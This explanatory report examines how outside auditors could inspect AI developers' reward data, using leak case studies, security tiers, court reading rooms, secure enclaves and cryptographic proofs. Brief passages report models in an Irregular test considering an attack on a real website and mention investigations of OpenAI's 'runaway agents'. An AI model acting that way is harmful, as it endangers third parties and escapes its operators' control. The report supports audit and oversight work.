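Employees have taken secrets with them before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the 2025 American indictment of a major technology company's employee, who was accused of uploading its proprietary information and leaving to start a company.

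Counting the people with access understates the risk that auditors add, because a spy could learn far more from an auditor than from a rater. If a developer already shares reward data with 5,000 people, five auditors increase the number by only 0.1%. But a rater might see 50 rubrics on one subject, while an auditor might see all 10,000, together with the grader prompts and the reward model.

### Leaks from data contractors

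In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had been managing work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents containing internal instructions, training data and other project materials, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Outsiders could also edit some of the files, so they might have been able to change what contractors read.

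Instructions for raters are similar to rubrics because they tell people which answers to prefer. The exposed files were therefore much the same kind of material that an auditor would want to see. However, nobody appears to have shown that a rival used them to train a model.

The Mercor breach began in March 2026, when a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free third-party tool that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos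 of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

It is less certain that reward data leaked. Nolan describes the reports of exposed client datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed, but The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists training methods among what the attack exposed.

Meta stopped all its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other leading developers were reconsidering theirs, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026). But OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had affected its proprietary data, according to Benzinga, and said that its users' data was safe.

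The best-documented harm was to Mercor's contractors. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists at least seven class actions over exposed personal information, including biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. There is no public evidence that a rival used Mercor's files to copy a model's behaviour, but this offers only limited reassurance because a company that trained on stolen rubrics would have good reason to hide it.

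Developers also leak information themselves. The security firm Halborn reports that the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked in April 2026 through a file posted by mistake to a public software repository.

### The short record of outside audits

There appears to be no public case of an outside auditor leaking a developer's reward data. The closest recent incident involved Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Irregular made up a company name for a test without noticing that it matched a real website, and in a small fraction of runs the models considered attacking the site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company has no evidence that any customer's data leaked. The incident shows that evaluators make mistakes, but it doesn't show that they leak their clients' secrets.

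There have been too few audits for a clean record to prove much about the risk of a leak. Suppose 20 comparable audits caused no leaks. If each had a 14% chance of causing one, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 20 would pass without a leak (0.86^20). Ruling out a 1% chance per audit with the same confidence would take about 300 audits in a row without a leak.

The true number of comparable audits may be well below 20. Most earlier audits gave outsiders only black-box access, so the auditors had no reward data to leak. Deep access is recent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, but not necessarily to rubrics or preference data.

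Some leaks also stay hidden. Many of the national security experts interviewed for RAND's 2024 report said the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This applies to developers as much as to auditors, so both the existing risk and the auditor's share of it could be higher than the known cases suggest.

### RAND's levels of attack and defence

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five levels by their resources, and matches each level with a level of defence that should probably stop those attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker levels and adapted the defences to protect what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The last column gives examples of the measures they added.

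| Level | Attacker's resources | Typical attacker | Added defences for know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist | Monitoring of key devices |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Opportunistic hacker | Sharing only with teams that need the information |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Criminal gang, disgruntled employee | Formal compartments, no personal devices |
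| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group | Isolated networks, checks on people leaving |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Top-priority state operation | No remote work, travel restrictions |

An auditor with permission to read the files is an insider, so level 2 is not enough. RAND's 2024 version leaves insiders out of its level 2 threat model and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system defended at that level.

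The 2024 framework suits reward models better than text files because it assumes that the data to protect is terabytes of weights, a size that makes theft easier to notice or prevent. One of its level 4 defences is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. If the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 39 hours to remove a 140-gigabyte reward model, but less than seven minutes for a 400-megabyte preference dataset and about a hundredth of a second for a 12-kilobyte grader prompt.

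The 2026 report says that small, simple secrets are harder to protect because one person can remember them or describe them in conversation. It mainly recommends dividing information into compartments so that few people know all of it. This approach suits grader prompts and carefully designed rubrics well. Neither report covers preference datasets, since the earlier one leaves out training data and the 2026 one leaves out raw datasets, but many of the same defences would help protect them.

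The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit misconfigured systems, exposed credentials, former employees and tampered software. The two contractor cases fit that judgement, since Scale AI had set its documents to public and Mercor was compromised through tampered software.

The levels can also be used to check whether a developer's objections are consistent with its own practice. If contractors read a set of rubrics at home on their own laptops, the developer is not protecting those rubrics at level 3, let alone level 5, so it could hardly refuse to show them to an auditor for lack of a level 5 facility. It could reasonably ask for more protection if the auditor wanted the complete collection of rubrics, which no contractor sees.

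### Calculating the added leak risk

Let p be the chance that the data leaks without an audit, and q the chance that it leaks through the auditor, both over the period in which the data is valuable. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one leak is p + q − pq. Subtracting p leaves the part that the audit adds:

Added leak risk = q(1 − p)

If the data has a 10% chance of leaking without an audit, and the auditor independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the audit adds 1% × 90% = 0.9 percentage points of risk, for a total of 10.9%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. In 1,000 such cases, the data would leak in 100 without any audit. The auditor would leak it in 10, but in one of those it would have leaked anyway.

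This correction lowers the expected loss in the report's first invented example from $4 million to $3.6 million.

The result depends heavily on the attacker and on what the auditor holds:

| Illustrative case | p | q | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 1% | 0.9 |
| Stronger attacker, who threatens developer and auditor alike | 60% | 5% | 2.0 |
| Stronger attacker, who finds the auditor much the easier target | 10% | 20% | 18.0 |
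| Five auditors, each with a 1% chance of a leak | 10% | 4.9% | 4.4 |
| Complete collection that seldom leaves the developer | 1% | 1% | 0.99 |

In the third case, an auditor with poor security could almost triple the total chance of a leak, from 10% to 28%, because an attacker could get the data through the auditor without defeating the developer's defences.

In the last case, the auditor adds little risk in absolute terms but nearly doubles the existing risk. This case matters because past leaks may have exposed only fragments. If a contractor has leaked 200 of 10,000 rubrics, the other 9,800 are still secret, and p should be the chance that the whole set gets out. With the rubrics priced at $12 million, as in the earlier example, an auditor who holds them all adds an expected loss of about $119,000, while one who sees only 200 adds at most $2,400.

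Assuming independence simplifies the calculation but can overstate or understate the added risk. If the same tampered software infects the developer and the auditor, their leaks will tend to happen together. If the data would have leaked elsewhere anyway in half of the cases where the auditor leaks it, the added risk in the starting case falls from 0.9 to 0.5 points. But a password stolen from the auditor might let a hacker into the developer's network, and the formula would then understate the risk unless q included that route.

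### Whether existing leaks justify more access

A developer can argue that existing leaks of reward data are a reason to tighten access, even though supporters of audits might take them as evidence that one more reader hardly matters. After the Mercor breach, for example, Meta did not respond by sending its files to more companies.

The arithmetic supports the developer's objection. An existing risk, p, of 10% offsets only a tenth of the auditor's risk, q. It would have to be around 90% to offset most of q, and a developer with that much risk would urgently need to fix its security. As it did so, p would fall and the added risk would rise back toward q.

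But tightening access does not require excluding auditors. RAND's recommended defences against theft rely on outsiders. Level 2 in the 2024 report includes mandatory external reviews, and level 3 calls for an elite outside team to attack the system with access to its design and code. RAND accepts the risk of admitting them because they find weaknesses that staff have missed.

A developer could also offset the auditor's risk by reducing access elsewhere, perhaps by closing old contractors' accounts or giving each vendor fewer rubrics. In the starting case, cutting the existing chance of a leak from 10% to about 9.1% would bring the total back to 10% with the auditor included. The developer could still object, correctly, that making those cuts and refusing the audit would be safer, so an audit has to be worth its added risk however badly the developer protects the data now.

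## On-site reading rooms

In an on-site reading room, an auditor examines reward data on the developer's equipment and takes no copy away. A hacker who gets into the auditor's own computers therefore finds little, which could remove much of the risk that an audit adds. In the earlier example, an auditor with poor security added 18 percentage points to the chance of a leak. If nine tenths of that increase comes from the auditor's own computers, and a reading room eliminates that part, the audit adds only 1.8 points.

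No AI company appears to have published rules for showing reward data in such a room. But several have had to show other training data to people suing them, and the rules for those visits are public.

### How a room works

The New York Times, the Daily News and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copying their articles to train its models. In October 2024 a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), which set the terms for the newspapers' lawyers and experts to inspect the training data.

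The newspapers had to give OpenAI each visitor's name at least five business days before that person's first visit. Every visitor signed a confidentiality agreement. On the day of the visit, they showed government photo identification and signed a log when they entered and left.

The room had to be at OpenAI's San Francisco offices or another secure place that OpenAI chose. It held a laptop linked to the computer that stored the data, but not to any unauthorized machine. Visitors could not bring in phones, cameras, drives or computers. OpenAI could watch them only from outside the room, and only to check that they were not copying or transmitting data. OpenAI also had to provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access.

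OpenAI supplied software for viewing and searching the data. Visitors could ask for other programs by providing licensed copies seven days ahead, and OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse. They could also leave searches running overnight if they gave notice.

Visitors typed their notes on a separate computer. They could record file names and statistics, such as the number of matches for a search, but could not copy any training data or encrypt their notes. At the end of the day they copied the notes to a drive while OpenAI supervised. It is less clear how closely a developer may check such notes, since they can reveal the other side's legal strategy. Anthropic made a similar agreement with authors who were suing it, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code* (2025). Under that agreement,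 Anthropic's lawyers should not review the visitors' electronic notes.

OpenAI's visitors could request an excerpt to take away by saving it, with its file name and line numbers, in a folder called "Print Request". OpenAI then had seven business days to supply the excerpt or object, and the court would settle any dispute the two sides could not resolve. Despite the folder's name, OpenAI supplied electronic copies, so some training data could end up on computers belonging to the newspapers' lawyers.

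Rooms for source code can be stricter. In the authors' lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, the *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) allowed each side's outside lawyers and no more than three outside experts to see the code on a computer with no network connection. They could print at most 50 consecutive pages.

### Which leaks a room prevents

A reading room is effective against bulk copying. Someone with a USB stick could copy a 400-megabyte preference dataset in seconds, but a visitor to a reading room would have to memorize the material or smuggle out notes. A visitor who could secretly transcribe 20 words a minute would need 833 hours to copy 10,000 rubrics of 100 words each, but only 100 minutes to copy a 2,000-word grader prompt.

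Supervisors might notice a visitor copying out a short prompt, but they cannot stop the visitor from remembering its gist. The developer could show each auditor only part of the prompt, but then nobody outside the company would see how its instructions interact. For short texts, the developer must rely mainly on the auditor's character and legal duty of confidentiality.

### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

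Authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates reached their own inspection agreement with OpenAI in September 2024. Futurism described it as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view its training data. A federal magistrate judge in California adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The newspapers' experts began work in October.

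OpenAI had made several hundred terabytes of text available, far too much to read, so the inspection depended on search tools. In a joint letter on November 1, OpenAI and the newspapers suing it gave the judge conflicting accounts of how well the tools worked. The newspapers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some software, installed other programs late or wrongly, and shut down searches that were still running. Their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room and found millions of the newspapers' works, but were far from finished.

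OpenAI blamed the newspapers' consultants for overloading the file system with malformed searches, and said the disruptions stopped once the consultants managed the computing resources better. It said it had installed hundreds of tools, but that the newspapers had also requested hundreds of irrelevant ones, including map and audio software and some programs that did not exist. It also said other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly.

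It is unclear from the letter who was at fault, but on either account the visitors depended on their opponent's engineers whenever they needed a new tool or the system failed.

MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes a letter in which the newspapers say that on November 14, OpenAI engineers erased their programs and search results from one of two virtual machines the company had set up for them. The newspapers did not accuse OpenAI of doing it deliberately. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)* explains that OpenAI recovered most of the data, but the newspapers could not use it without the original folder structure. Their team had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI disputed the newspapers' account in a letter. A sealed backup every evening would have limited the loss.

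The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself, according to the News Plaintiffs' (2026) motion asking the court to punish the company. They allege that OpenAI had already searched for their articles, although its lawyers told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data. They want OpenAI to pay for their lawyers' and experts' time in the room. OpenAI replied that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars providing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The newspapers were still waiting for a ruling on their copyright claims in early November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

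Courts have sometimes required more access than a reading room provides. In January 2025, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had offered only the documents longer than 20,000 words, and warned that the full dataset would be stored on a less secure system. The judge told the two sides to file an updated security plan under seal. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) also describes a ruling that authors suing Meta could learn about the datasets used to fine-tune its Llama models. The judge in that case did not make Meta produce the raw versions because they were so large. Fine-tuning data is closer to reward data than the general text in OpenAI's reading room is.

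These cases weaken the claim that developers cannot safely admit outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to admit people who were trying to win large sums from them, and there appears to be no public report of a leak from the rooms. But both companies were under court pressure, and a judge could punish any visitor who broke the rules. A voluntary audit would need another way to enforce its rules.

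### Huawei's evaluation centre

Britain's experience with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, shows what inspectors can do over many years. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in 2010 to examine the Huawei products used in British phone networks, because the government wanted to know whether they were safe. The centre is in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. Huawei employed the staff, who held British security clearances. A government-led board oversaw the centre and reported to the national security adviser.

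The inspectors had a conflict of interest because they were on Huawei's payroll, but the board's public reports were critical. Its 2019 report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, according to Skadden (2019), a law firm. The report did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. The board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks, Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post. So inspectors can publish damaging findings without revealing the code they examined.

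The centre also had trouble showing that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a compiler turns into a binary that the equipment runs. Compiling the same source code twice can produce slightly different binaries, for example because the compiler records the time. If the binary the centre compiled from Huawei's source code differed from the installed one, the cause could be a harmless timestamp or a hidden change.

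The remedy is a repeatable build, a process that always turns the same source code into the same binary. According to Capacity Media, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product used in the country, so that HCSEC could routinely match installed binaries to the source code it held. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on this matching during 2020, a decade after HCSEC opened, but no overall improvement that year toward the software quality the government expected.

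### Court-ordered review of forensic software

Criminal courts have had to decide whether a defendant may inspect secret software that helped produce the evidence. In 2017, police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting. Conventional methods could not analyse the DNA on the guns, so prosecutors sent the test data to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source of DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code to check whether the program worked as the company claimed.

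Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, replied that the code was a trade secret, that the defence did not need it, and that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. He added that at ten lines an hour, a person would take about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. The company nevertheless offered a supervised inspection. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a decision of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, sets out the company's terms and those the defence wanted.

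| | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Standalone, no storage devices | Standalone |
| Software | No means of running the code | Whatever the review requires |
| Notes | Handwritten, and surrendered to the company | Notes, short extracts and screenshots |
| Experts who work for competitors | Barred | Barred |
| Penalty for a breach | Automatic $1 million fine and broad liability | Civil and criminal sanctions |

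Nathaniel Adams, the defence's expert, objected that a rigorous review required running the code and that he would need to consult biologists and statisticians by email. He did not believe any expert would accept unlimited liability. Cybergenetics later let the expert keep the notes but held to most of its other terms, and the trial judge denied the defence's request.

The appeal court reversed that decision in February 2021. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," it wrote, and ordered access under a protective order. The defence was also entitled to records of the program's design, testing, bugs and changes. The court did not itself write the order's detailed terms.

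The court was influenced by what reviewers had found in other secret programs. Adams had examined FST, a DNA program that New York City used in thousands of prosecutions, and found that its code did not carry out the method described in its own validation studies. The city had to abandon it. Reviewers also found significant errors in the code of the Alcotest, a breathalyser. The court also cited coding errors in STRmix, a rival of TrueAllele, but its developer said that some of the comments about the software in the case were incorrect (STRmix, 2021).

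These examples show that reading and running code can reveal faults that validation studies miss. The opinion does not count the reviews that found nothing serious, so the examples do not show how often this happens. The court relied on a defendant's right to a fair trial, so its decision does not give an AI auditor a right of access.

Upturn, a non-profit that filed a brief in Pickett's case, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on the evidence was newer than every validation study the company cited. A later change could have introduced an error even if the older versions had worked perfectly.

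### What an auditor of reward data would need

An auditor who took one minute to read each preference pair would need about 1,667 hours, or 42 working weeks, to read 100,000 of them. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's runaway agents had six days on site. If they had only read pairs, at that pace and for eight and a half hours a day, they would have finished about 9,200 between them.

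Even someone who read every pair could miss a slight bias. Suppose one answer flatters the user more than the other in 8,000 pairs, and raters preferred the more flattering answer 53% of the time. The standard error, which measures how far luck would typically move that percentage, is √(0.25/8,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. A three-point difference from 50% is therefore strong evidence that raters preferred flattery. In a sample of 200 such pairs, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the auditor could not distinguish the bias from luck.

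To find those 8,000 pairs, the auditor would need a language model in the room to label pairs, and a computer powerful enough to run it. The standard software in Anthropic's room was Python and four packages for analysing data and text. These could count answers containing the word "brave", but would miss most flattery.

The auditor also has to run the grader on new answers, because reading 70 billion weights does not reveal which answers a reward model scores highly. In a room that permits only reading, the auditor could find a rule against flattery in the grader prompt, but could not check whether the reward model's scores reflect it. A 140-gigabyte reward model will not fit in an ordinary laptop's memory, but the auditor could use a laptop linked to a larger computer, as in OpenAI's room.

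Finally, the auditor has to confirm that the files in the room are the ones the developer used. Training logs can record each answer and its score, so the auditor could pick 150 logged answers at random and score them again with the reward model in the room. If the developer had used a different grader for 2% of the answers, and it gave noticeably different scores, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.98^150). Rebuilding the assistant from its reward data, as HCSEC tried to rebuild Huawei's binaries, would be very expensive and would not give an identical model.

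Some mismatches would occur without any tampering, because a language model that grades from a prompt may give the same answer seven out of ten once and eight the next time. The auditor would have to repeat the scoring to learn how much it normally varies. A match would not prove honesty, because a developer willing to swap the files could also alter the logs. Cryptographic records made during training would be harder to fake.

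The auditor, not the developer, should choose the sample. In the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI, the company had to provide 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to the News Plaintiffs, it replaced more than 1.7 million of the conversations originally selected, because of deletions and a processing error, and then applied over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. The judge called the result "unusable". A developer could reasonably remove users' names from a preference dataset, but if it removed much of the answers' text, the auditor could no longer tell what the raters had rewarded.

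The developer runs the reading-room computer, so it may see what the auditor searches for and could change a suspicious file before the auditor reaches it. The developer should therefore freeze the files before the first search. An outside party could hold the search records and release them only if someone suspects a leak.

Banning tools from a reading room would do little to protect large files. A developer might object that an auditor could use tools to hide stolen text in a table of results, but a four-digit number can carry only about 13 bits. Smuggling out a 400-megabyte preference dataset would take about 240 million numbers, which any supervisor would notice. A 12-kilobyte grader prompt would fit into roughly 7,200 numbers, so an auditor allowed to take out only 500 would hold less than a tenth of it. A ban also wouldn't stop an auditor from memorizing the prompt.

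## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is a protected computing environment that runs agreed code on confidential data and releases only agreed outputs. The auditor sends in a program instead of reading the data, and the developer doesn't need to see the test questions. Cryptographic proofs can also remove the need to trust the hardware, but they take far more computing power.

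### How an enclave audit works

Makers of enclave chips, such as Intel and AMD, burn secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure for testing a secret model with secret questions. An audit of a reward model could follow the same steps:

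1. The developer gives the auditor a mock reward model, which has the same inputs and outputs as the real one but invented contents. The auditor uses it to write and debug the test.
2. Both sides read the audit code and agree on what it may release.
3. One side starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. This gives that side no special power except to switch the enclave off.
4. The chip calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing one character of the file changes it completely. The chip signs the hashes and sends them to both sides. This signed report is called remote attestation.
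5. Each side compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If they match, the developer uploads the reward model, encrypted so that only this enclave can open it, and the auditor uploads the test questions in the same way.
6. The enclave runs the code, sends out the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

A matching hash is useful only if somebody knows which program produces it. The software therefore needs published source code and a repeatable build, as Britain wanted for Huawei's products. One honest person who rebuilds the software and gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

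Either side may want to hide part of its code. Trask and colleagues allow this if the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A developer could then conceal how its grader works while showing that the grader cannot copy the auditor's questions.

### What each side must still trust

Both sides must trust the chip maker, which vouches for the signatures and supplies low-level software that outsiders cannot rebuild. They must also trust that the chip maker and the cloud company will not collude against them, and that the published software has no serious flaws.

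The developer has to be sure that the audit code releases nothing beyond the agreed results. It can check this by reading the code.

The auditor has a harder problem, because attestation shows what software is running but not where an uploaded file came from. A developer that read the audit code and saw that it tested for flattery could upload a reward model retrained to pass that test.

### Testing whether a grader favours its maker

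Suppose an auditor suspects that a company's reward model gives higher scores to answers that praise the company. The auditor writes 2,000 questions, each with two answers that differ only in whether they praise the company or a rival. If the auditor instead compared answers with and without praise, a difference might show only that the reward model gives higher scores to praise in general, or to longer answers.

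The enclave scores all 4,000 answers. For each question i, it subtracts the score of the answer that praises the rival from the score of the answer that praises the developer, which gives a difference d_i. It then releases two numbers:

Mean difference = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / n

Standard error = s / √n

Here n is 2,000 and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the differences vary. If the mean is 0.12 and s is 0.9, the standard error is 0.020 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.16, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.12 means a 53% chance of preferring the answer that praises the developer. That is a slight bias, but training could reinforce it whenever the company came up.

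The auditor receives two figures, 0.12 and 0.020, without seeing any weights or individual scores. The developer has not seen the questions, so it cannot train next year's reward model to pass the same test.

### Trials so far

Nobody appears to have published an enclave audit of reward data, but three trials have tested language models in enclaves. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first in 2024 with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). For the second, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype at the University of Cambridge (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). Google announced the third in August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

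| Trial | Model | Test material | Hardware | Real secrets involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2, an old public model standing in for Anthropic's | Five rows of a biology dataset, standing in for the institute's tests | NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, Microsoft's cloud | None |
| Cambridge, 2025 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a public model | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Ordinary processor, Amazon's cloud | None |
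| Google, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model | Unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute | NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, Google's cloud | The model and the prompts |

The 2024 trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone involved on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation, which would probably take much longer with real secrets and lawyers. Trask and colleagues likewise report that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, were the main bottleneck in 2026.

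Schnabl and colleagues found that processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in their enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave roughly doubled the cost of using an ordinary processor, and most of its 48-fold gap with the graphics chip came from the difference in hardware. The researchers expected a version with a suitable graphics chip to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. NVIDIA puts the slowdown from its enclaves below 5%.

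Even the expensive version is affordable for an audit. If each of the 4,000 answers in the praise test comes to 500 tokens with its question, the test would use 2 million tokens and cost $116 at the Cambridge price. The test would take nearly two weeks on one machine, though, and an 8-billion-weight model is much smaller than many reward models.

To fit the model into the enclave's memory, the Cambridge team stored its weights at lower precision. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip, although the two set-ups also handled different lengths of text. An auditor of a compressed reward model would be testing a slightly different grader from the original. The team's design does let an enclave compress the model and certify which original the copy came from.

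Google's trial is the best evidence that a large developer will put a proprietary model in an enclave for outsiders to test. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, decrypted and judged the model's answers to the MLCommons prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The published accounts don't include scores.

Trask and colleagues disclose that the trial also fell short of the full design. Google could not rewrite all its code to use only open components, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Outsiders could not independently rebuild the exact operating system. Google owned the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had good protection against its prompts leaking into training data by accident, but weaker protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. A cloud company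 independent of both sides would be a better host for an audit of reward data.

Model size is another obstacle. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* said that such methods would have to become significantly more efficient to be practical for the most capable models. The chip in Google's trial had 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 140-gigabyte reward model at full precision, and Trask and colleagues describe linking many chips as a next step. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says that this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium chips. Developers that run their graders on those chips would have to adapt the graders.

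### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers reported defeating protections in Intel's and AMD's enclaves by tampering with a server's memory hardware, in some cases with cheap equipment. Some also obtained keys used for attestation, which would let an attacker pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. Trask and colleagues were therefore too optimistic in writing that a cloud company could not recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory.

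The chip makers fixed some weaknesses with updates but mostly considered physical tampering outside the scope of their products' protections. Attestation reports include the version of the chip's low-level software, so a developer can refuse to send data to a machine that lacks the latest fixes. This check does not protect against attacks that have no fix.

The server's location therefore matters. A server in the auditor's office exposes the reward data to physical attack, while one in the developer's data centre could let the developer read the auditor's questions or forge the results. A guarded data centre that neither side controls reduces both risks, and most hackers who might break into an auditor's network could not get into the building.

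Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a reader can choose which attestation to believe. But this makes a leak more likely, because an attacker needs to break only one of the enclaves.

### Commitments

A commitment stops the developer from changing a file undetected after the audit begins. The developer calculates a hash of the file together with a long random number and gives the hash to the auditor. The random number prevents the auditor from guessing a short rubric and checking the guess against the hash. When the developer later loads the file into an enclave, the enclave recalculates the hash. If the developer has altered even one preference label, the hashes will not match.

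A developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing every row of a preference dataset, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To check one row out of 100,000, an auditor needs only that row and 17 other hashes, so the developer can show a random sample without revealing the rest.

A cryptographic commitment lets the auditor check that the files have not changed since the developer committed to them. If the developer commits when training starts, the auditor can detect any later change, but if it commits on the morning of the audit, it may already have swapped the files. In either case, the commitment does not show that the developer used the files in training.

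### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince an auditor that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data or using special hardware. Software expresses the calculation as a set of polynomial equations, and the proof shows that they hold at points the developer could not choose in advance, so a false result would almost certainly fail the check.

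In the praise test, the developer would first commit to its reward model. The auditor would then send the 4,000 answers, and the developer would return the mean difference, the standard error and a proof that both figures came from the committed model. Unlike an enclave audit, this would show the developer the questions. The developer could not change the model in time to affect this audit, but the auditor would need new questions for the next one.

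Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit that works in two stages. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. It can then answer an auditor's questions about either, with a proof for each answer. The researchers priced several audits of small models:

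| Question | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a recommender rank an item unusually low, to within 5 percentage points? | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | Film ratings | $10.59 |
| Do any training images resemble a copyright holder's image? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | Film ratings | $8,456 |

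ZkAudit hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture. It also does not protect against tampering with the training data before the developer commits to it.

Proofs for language models have become much cheaper since then. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the calculations of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. At the same rate, proving the 2 million tokens in the praise test would take about 12.5 hours and cost about $31.

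However, Sable is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would expose a secret model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve system does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it handles about 111 tokens a second on one chip for a Llama model with 400 billion weights. At that rate, the praise test would take about five hours. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

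In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed an audit much like the praise test. The developer commits to a model, then proves how differently it performs on two sets of text that the auditor chooses. Proving the main operations for a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens took 131 seconds, but the team did not time the complete audit.

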